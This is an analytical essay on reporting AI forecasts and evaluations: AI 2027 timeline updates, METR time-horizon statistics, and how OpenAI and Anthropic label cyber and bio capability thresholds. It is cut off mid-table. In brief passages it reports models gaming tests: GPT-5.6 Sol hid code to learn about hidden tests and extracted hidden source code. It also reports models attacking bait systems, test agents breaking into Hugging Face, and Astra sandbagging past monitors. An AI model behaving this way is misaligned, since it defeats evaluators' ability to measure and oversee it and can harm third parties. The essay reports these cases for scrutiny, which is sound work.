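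The post's subtitle was less careful: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo went a little further on social media. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him in full: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." If someone shortens this by dropping "it seems like", it becomes a deterministic prediction.

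The update contains qualifications that the sentence lacks. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The word "likely" has no number attached, and the authors' separate calculations gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that range reflects differences between the authors, at least one of them thought such a system would probably not exist by the end of 2027. A reader who remembers the original story, in which the explosion produces superintelligence within the year, would take "will be happening in 2027" as a much stronger prediction.

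The condition matters even more because the same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If the industry pauses and 2027 passes quietly, the unconditional sentence will look false, and people who dislike the policy can easily quote it against the post.

The update itself also warranted caution. The most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. A result that unlikely suggests that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues wrote "if they're right" about METR and warned that their own hurried modelling might contain errors, but the title includes neither caveat.

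Others who followed the same news were less sure. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam went further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. METR's estimate, however, concerns Anthropic, whose data Naam hardly uses because the company has published less detail.

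Some coverage of the November update was better than January's. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, said in its headline that a super AI researcher "may" arrive next year. The article kept the assumption of no slowdown, reported that three of the methods gave dates more than a year apart, and separated the figures that outsiders could check from those that rested on METR's judgement.

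### A wrong date that kept travelling

Four weeks earlier, on 12 October, Voss (2026) reported the opposite in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034".

The AI Futures Project's dated record contradicts both dates in this account. Kokotajlo last gave 2027 as his median in January 2025, before the scenario came out. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 launched and the end of 2029 in August 2025. By November it was 2030, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. The record contains no forecast of 2034 from him.

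The body of Voss's article suggests where the date came from. It puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, rather than AGI, at around 2034. In January Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so the coding date fits Lifland's forecast. The group's website was then showing a run based on Lifland's inputs, which newspapers had already mistaken for Kokotajlo's opinion. The most likely explanation is that 2034 was the date for superintelligence in that run, and that the October headline attributed it to a different author, applied it to AGI, and presented the output of a single run as a median.

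A genuine quotation made the claim more convincing. Voss quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The words match a post Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025, but that post gave his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Even a correct account of January's forecast would have been out of date by October, after the updates in April and August. Someone who read Voss in October and Kokotajlo's post in November would conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast by seven years in a month. Voss presents the supposed retreat alongside the views of sceptics such as Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, who regards claims of imminent AGI as marketing. Marcus's argument doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's dates, but the 2034 figure makes it look as though a leading forecaster had conceded the point.

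### What authors, editors and readers could have done

AI 2027 could have kept its title and put the odds beneath it: "A fast scenario, with about one chance in five of coming true this soon." This would have used Alexander's estimate and required no changes to the story. It could also have included a table in April 2025 with each author's modal year, median and 80% range for each milestone, and repeated the same columns in every update. The January correction supplied much of this information, but only after newspapers had supplied their own interpretations.

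The November announcement needed one more sentence that would stay accurate when quoted on its own, such as "Unless companies or governments slow AI down, we think it will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, and there's a 35–65% chance that it could do all office work by the end of that year." This is longer and less dramatic than Kokotajlo's version, but it still supports his call for a pause, since even a 35% chance would be alarming.

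An editor handling a story about a changed forecast can ask whose forecast it is, which milestone it covers, and whether the old and new figures are the same kind of summary. Any of these questions would have exposed a problem in the January articles. For an article published months later, the editor should also look for a newer forecast. The group's January post now links to the April update, so finding it would have taken a minute or two.

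Readers can do the same check, and they can decide now how to judge the forecasts when 2027 is over. If the year ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will count against what Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in November 2026, unless someone has deliberately slowed development since then. It will not discredit what Kokotajlo believed in April 2025, because he thought a later date more likely than not.

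## Reporting what a model can do

AI 2027's forecasters moved their dates partly because of METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. The chart shows each model as a single point. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

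Even an interval that wide covers only part of the uncertainty, because a confidence interval usually allows only for the limited number of attempts and tasks. A test result can misstate a model's ability for other reasons. The analysts may have fitted the wrong curve, and the software around the model may have helped or hindered it. The testers may have put little effort into drawing out what the model can do, or the model may have seen the answers in training. The tasks may also differ greatly from the work that readers care about.

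### What ten runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out simulated attacks on computer networks from start to finish. It has reported 3 completed attacks in 10 runs in one case and 6 in 10 in another. If the runs in each case were independent tries at the same attack, the 95% intervals for the underlying success rates are about 11–60% and 31–83%. These come from the Wilson formula, which suits small samples better than the usual plus-or-minus calculation:

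(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, p is the share that the model completed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so the counts are weak evidence that one success rate is higher than the other. If both rates were 45%, the counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. With 30 and 60 completed attacks in 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 22–40% and 50–69%, and few people would dispute the difference.

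Ten failures in ten runs would give an interval for the success rate from zero to about 28%. A report can therefore say that the model completed none of ten runs, but the evidence is far too weak to say that the model can't carry out the attack. This difference matters when a company uses such a test to decide on safeguards, and so does the number of times a real attacker could try. At a 30% success rate, someone with ten independent tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

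Repeating a task does not make up for having few tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each, always passing six and always failing the other four. It passes 60 of 100 attempts, but the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks. The interval for its pass rate on similar tasks is therefore 31–83%, based on 6 passes in 10, rather than the 50–69% that 60 passes on 100 different tasks would give.

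Real models come partway to this extreme. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again on a task of that length may therefore help little.

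### From passes and failures to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, wanted to express AI ability in human terms. It timed people on software and research tasks, then looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's calculation now has four steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply n times together and take the nth root). If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates one.
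2. The model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, 80% or another success rate.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

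chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

It has two adjustable numbers. The 50% time horizon is h, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. The 228 tasks in its suite belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, which stops the largest families from dominating. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

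p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original figures were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. When p is 0.8, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β). Solving this gives β = ln 4 ÷ ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The curve is shallow, so doubling the task length from 289 to 578 minutes lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%.

The same formula will produce a figure for any success rate:

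| Success rate | Time horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

A sceptic could use the last two rows to claim that Opus 4.5 was dependable only on trivial tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a chart based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability, and notes that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right about both, and the formula can't supply the missing data.

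Two numbers have to describe the whole curve, so its shape at one end affects its shape at the other. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

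In a note METR published on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors writes that horizons at 99% and above "cannot be fit at all" with the present tasks. Measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The problem is less severe at 95%, but a 95% horizon of two minutes for Opus 4.5 would still depend mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. A buyer who needs a 95% success rate should test the model many times on their own kind of task.

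### What METR's interval covers

METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by redrawing the data. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original suite. It does the same for the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The horizon for Opus 4.5 was below 1 hour 49 minutes in 2.5% of the rounds.

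Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided because few tasks are long enough to challenge the strongest models. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not test the upper part of the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite in use at that time.

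Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the models' separate intervals suggest, because a test suite that happens to favour one model tends to favour the others too. But the note on limits says there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

In March 2026, METR estimated how much several other choices affect the results. The table combines those estimates with the earlier note's comparison across fields.

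| Source of uncertainty | In the 95% interval? | Effect on recent models' time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Few attempts and few tasks | Yes | Often a factor of two in each direction |
| Shape of the curve | No | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter, 80% horizon up to twice as long |
| Errors in the human times | No | 50% horizon perhaps 30% shorter, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Including public tasks | No | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 5–10% for other models |
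| Test set-up and effort | No | Depends on the model and the test |
| Kind of work | No | 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting method by removing a penalty that grew with the square of β and so favoured shallow curves. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The β of 0.58 for Opus 4.5 comes from the old method, so it is probably too low, which is another reason to distrust the two-minute figure.

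The analyst also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that a separate slope (β) for each model mostly adds noise. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed inside the published intervals, though partly because the intervals are so wide.

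The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, which would inflate the strongest models' horizons. METR added more noise, measured the effect and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, although the extrapolation is very uncertain.

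ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the calculation, and the intervals widened by only 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28–47%. The known corrections point in different directions, so a writer can't fix METR's figure by subtracting a percentage.

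### Leaked answers

If a task's solution was in a model's training data, the model can pass by reproducing it. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a simple check is to recalculate the time horizon without them. Doing this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced nearly all of the drop to a handful of long machine-learning tasks, although the drop looks like evidence of leaked answers. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. A reader can't fully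 rule out leaked answers, so a report should give both figures.

### Tools, effort and cheating

A model takes most tests through a harness, software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the test. The harness can greatly affect the score, as it did for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra got that score with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness.

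Both scores are genuine. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models in the same set-up, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software suited to it. Someone assessing danger would usually want the higher figure, because a capable attacker may also build better tools. More runs with the neutral harness would narrow the interval around 62.7% but would not reveal that a better set-up existed.

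Testers also have to find a set-up that works. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set, because adjusting the set-up on the tasks used for scoring would inflate the score. Afterwards it checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a low score from an afternoon's testing is weak evidence that the model can't do the tasks.

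Models can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

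A hypothetical example shows why the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, and it passes 40 honestly, fails 40 and passes 20 by cheating. Suppose also that its curve has the slope worked out above for Opus 4.5.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 4 hours |
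| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as passes | 60% | 16 hours |

Counting them as failures best predicts how much useful work the model will do, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. A tester should publish all three figures and the number of attempts affected. The transcripts are worth describing too, since breaking into a hidden test takes skills a security assessor would want to know about.

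### How far test tasks are from ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. METR also found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute levels.

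A combined score can hide differences between subject areas. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall score, at 166. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A company choosing a programming tool by overall score would have picked Astra, even though Claude Fable 5.1 did better on the software engineering tests.

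In July 2026 METR proposed a measure meant to be closer to real work, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, a figure it called very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

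METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

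Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts the task length for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The headline gives no success rate, so a reader could easily think these models finish a week's work every time they are asked.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

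The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time is thus at most a tenth of a working week. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI and METR define success differently and OpenAI is reporting on its own products. Still, METR's caveats give reason to expect a gap in this direction. Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, because tests that software can score favour clear-cut tasks. Relatedly, Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically and therefore easy to train on.

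Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of the six lead its capabilities index. A trial at one research organisation is weak evidence about other workplaces, but it resembles the invented software engineering trial in earlier sections more closely than a time horizon does.

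### Does the chart mislead?

Some descriptions of METR's time-horizon chart overstate what it measures. Poleg writes in *The Task Horizon* that the length of work AI can complete "reliably" is growing exponentially, though the same page gives the success rate as 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete. Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes, could pass some much longer tasks and fail some much shorter ones.

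Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that no meaningful conclusion can come from the benchmark at all. His objections include:

- On the messier, more realistic half of the tasks in the original paper, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.
- Of the 35 task families he could trace from METR's largest source of tasks, 11 had public solutions.
- METR had only about three successful human times per task, mostly from people its staff knew professionally, and paid them by the hour.
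- When METR timed its own engineers on problems in its own code, they were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.
- The confidence intervals treat the human times as exact.

The 30% figure covers models up to early 2025, so it doesn't measure today's models. METR's later check on public tasks also weakens the argument from leaked solutions, since most models scored about as well without them. METR did pay bonuses for speed, but Witkin points out that the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. His strongest evidence is the comparison with METR's own engineers. If a model does a task that would take a contractor five hours but a specialist only one, the five-hour figure overstates the time the specialist's employer would save.

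METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but in its note on the measure's limits, the author accepts much of the criticism. The author agrees that top engineers would be faster than the contractors and that the exact horizon of any one model is imprecise. The author stands by the conclusions about the trend, which are that horizons doubled every six to seven months over the long run and that a straight extrapolation reached tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

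This defence works if the errors are proportionally about the same for short and long tasks. If every human time were double the true value, correcting them would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors probably grow with task length, because a specialist saves little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a long one.

Overestimating how long the longest tasks take a specialist distorts the doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose measured horizons rise from one minute to 16 hours, which is about ten doublings. If the one-minute tasks are timed correctly but the 16-hour tasks really take a specialist four hours, there were only about eight doublings, and each took a quarter longer than measured. If someone looks only at the rise from one hour to 16 hours, the same error at the top means there were two doublings instead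 of four, so the true doubling time is twice as long as the measured one.

So the long-run trend can hold despite an error large enough to invalidate an estimate of recent acceleration. METR's note reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but could not test whether stronger contractors had taken on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

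Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a human needs for it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability within the 2 to 30 minute range would look like a sudden improvement on METR's chart.

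Witkin is right that the chart can't show how much human labour a model replaces, and that its intervals are too narrow for many of the claims people make from it. But he goes too far in concluding that it carries no information. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and the measured errors are all far too small to account for that growth. Forecasters have reasonable support for using the long-run trend, but much less for relying on whether the doubling time is now three and a half months or five. Kokotajlo's calculation in August showed that a difference of that size can move a forecast by half a year.

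### What to report with a test result

A test report should contain:

- the exact model, the date, and the version of the test
- the number of tasks, the attempts at each and the number of passes, as in "6 of 10 runs"
- the interval, with a statement of what it allows for
- the success rate behind any time horizon, with no extension to rates that the data can't support
- the harness, tools and budget, and how long the testers spent improving the set-up
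- the number of cheating attempts, and the result under each way of treating them
- the share of tasks that were public, and the result without them
- who provided the human comparison, and how familiar they were with the work
- the main differences between the test and the work it stands for
- the result under at least one other reasonable analysis

The version of a test matters because a test can change while keeping its name. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The new figures mostly fell within the old intervals, but someone comparing an old figure with a new one could mistake the change of test for progress.

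Most of the list can go in a note below the result. The sentence that people will quote needs the success rate, the interval and the kind of task. For METR's original result on Opus 4.5, it could read:

> We estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on METR's self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled contractor new to the project about 5 hours. The 95% interval is 2 to 20 hours, which accounts only for the limited number of tasks and attempts. We expect the model to do worse on ordinary engineering work of the same length.

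## Saying how dangerous a model is

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this as a finding that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

Capability and risk are different. In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It was claiming that the model had a critical capability but an acceptable risk. Someone who read only Axios could think OpenAI was about to release a model whose risk it considered critical. OpenAI mixes up the words too. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model, treats that model as "High capability on biology" in the introduction and as "High risk" in the same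 field later on.

### Ability, tendency, safeguards and risk

"Dangerous" can refer to at least four things, and OpenAI published something about each of them for Astra.

| | Question | OpenAI's account of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What can the model do with good tools and no safeguards? | It found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both with strong defences, and built working attacks on them. |
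| Tendency | Does the model misuse that ability when nobody asks it to? | It attacked none of the bait systems in one set of tests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of them. |
| Safeguards | What stops a malicious user, or the model itself? | It refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks. Sol refused 59%. |
| Risk | With all this in place, how likely is harm, and how bad would it be? | OpenAI considers the risk "sufficiently" minimised and gives no probability. |

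A more capable model can pose much less risk than a less capable one. In an invented example, Model A would succeed at an attack half the time without safeguards, but its safeguards stop 999 in 1,000 attackers. Model B succeeds only 5% of the time, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. If 1,000 people try the attack with each model, the expected number of successes is 0.5 with Model A and 50 with Model B. Which model someone calls more dangerous will therefore depend on whether they mean ability or risk.

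A model can also do harm without a malicious user. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI designed the bait systems with that incident in mind. Astra's clean result is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and a widely used agent could encounter thousands of similar situations a day.

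### Shown, not shown, ruled out, or assumed

Developers usually judge a model's ability against a capability threshold, a level at which they have said they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

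After testing a model, a developer can be in one of four positions:

- **Danger shown:** the model did what the threshold describes, or something very close to it.
- **Danger not shown:** testers looked for the ability and did not see it, but they could have missed it.
- **Danger ruled out:** the tests were demanding enough that a model with the ability would almost certainly have revealed it.
- **Precautionary classification:** the developer treats the model as past the threshold because tests could not show that it is below it.

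A precautionary classification is a decision about safeguards, so a company can make one even when tests have not shown that a model has a dangerous ability. After the same inconclusive test, one company could truthfully announce that it found no dangerous ability, and another could truthfully say that it added safeguards as a precaution.

Ruling out a danger requires the strongest evidence. OpenAI treats every test of ability as a lower bound, because someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of the model. To rule out an ability, a developer needs a result so far below the threshold that better tools could not plausibly make up the difference. OpenAI claimed to have ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, where High means roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. It reported that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor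 at diagnosing 20 real problems from OpenAI's research. That is good evidence of no improvement, but it rules out High only if the predecessor was well below that level.

Dangerous capabilities are even harder to rule out in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them.

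### How "High" became "Critical"

OpenAI's wording on cyberattacks changed several times in ten months. The quotations below come from the system cards for two programming models, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and *Path to Astra*.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's words | Position |
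|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity" | Judged below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough" | High by precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Possibly Critical |
| 18 August 2026 | Astra | "may meet the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Possibly Critical |
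| 1 September 2026 | Astra | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Critical |

In November OpenAI had also forecast that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future", without giving a date or a probability. The forecast would have been hard to score even with a date, because in February OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

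OpenAI did say what triggered the February label. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each of these three skills, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required mark on all three. In simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if at least one of 16 tries succeeded. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102.

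OpenAI described passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Irregular, an outside security company, also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of longer attack scenarios, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes "High" as "a conservative deployment posture", a fair description of February's label. But readers can't tell from the word "High" whether OpenAI had shown that the model had the ability or had only failed to rule it out.

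The evidence for "Critical" was much more direct. To meet that threshold, a model must find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than Sol.

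OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real software while they supervised without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets, or meant different things by "hardened". The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, with no number given. OpenAI had good reason to move from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe", but the label still involves judgement.

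Even a single document can blur the difference between a finding and a precaution. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that the model "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but also that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". The second version fits the evidence better. Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of four tests, but one of those passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions in that test correctly, and the mark was 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model that may be able to answer questions it refuses, but it gives an upper limit on how many the model can answer correctly. The 90% score therefore justifies writing that High cannot be ruled out, but not that the model reaches it.

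### Anthropic's "low" and "very low"

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. A model at CB-2 can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

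Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model is past the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it were, and did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It determined that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, largely because other evidence indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. This argument works only if Mythos 5 is below the threshold.

Anthropic also labels risk separately from ability. It rates the catastrophic risk from CB-1 abilities, with its safeguards in place, as "low but still not negligible". It rates the alignment risk of Opus 5, the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low".

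"Very low" can describe more than one level of risk. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as posing very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Mowshowitz quotes a similar phrase about Opus 5 in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The comparisons are useful because they show whether risk is rising or falling. But if the risk doubled with each release, five releases would multiply it by 32, and "very low" doesn't specify the level at which Anthropic would have to stop using the phrase.

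The probability scales that intelligence agencies use would not help much here. The lowest term on the British yardstick covers everything up to about 5%, and few people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe very low. A scale for this purpose needs finer steps below 5%, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

The table sets out what lies behind each label and what evidence ought to change it.

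| Label | Main basis | Evidence that should move it | Number behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
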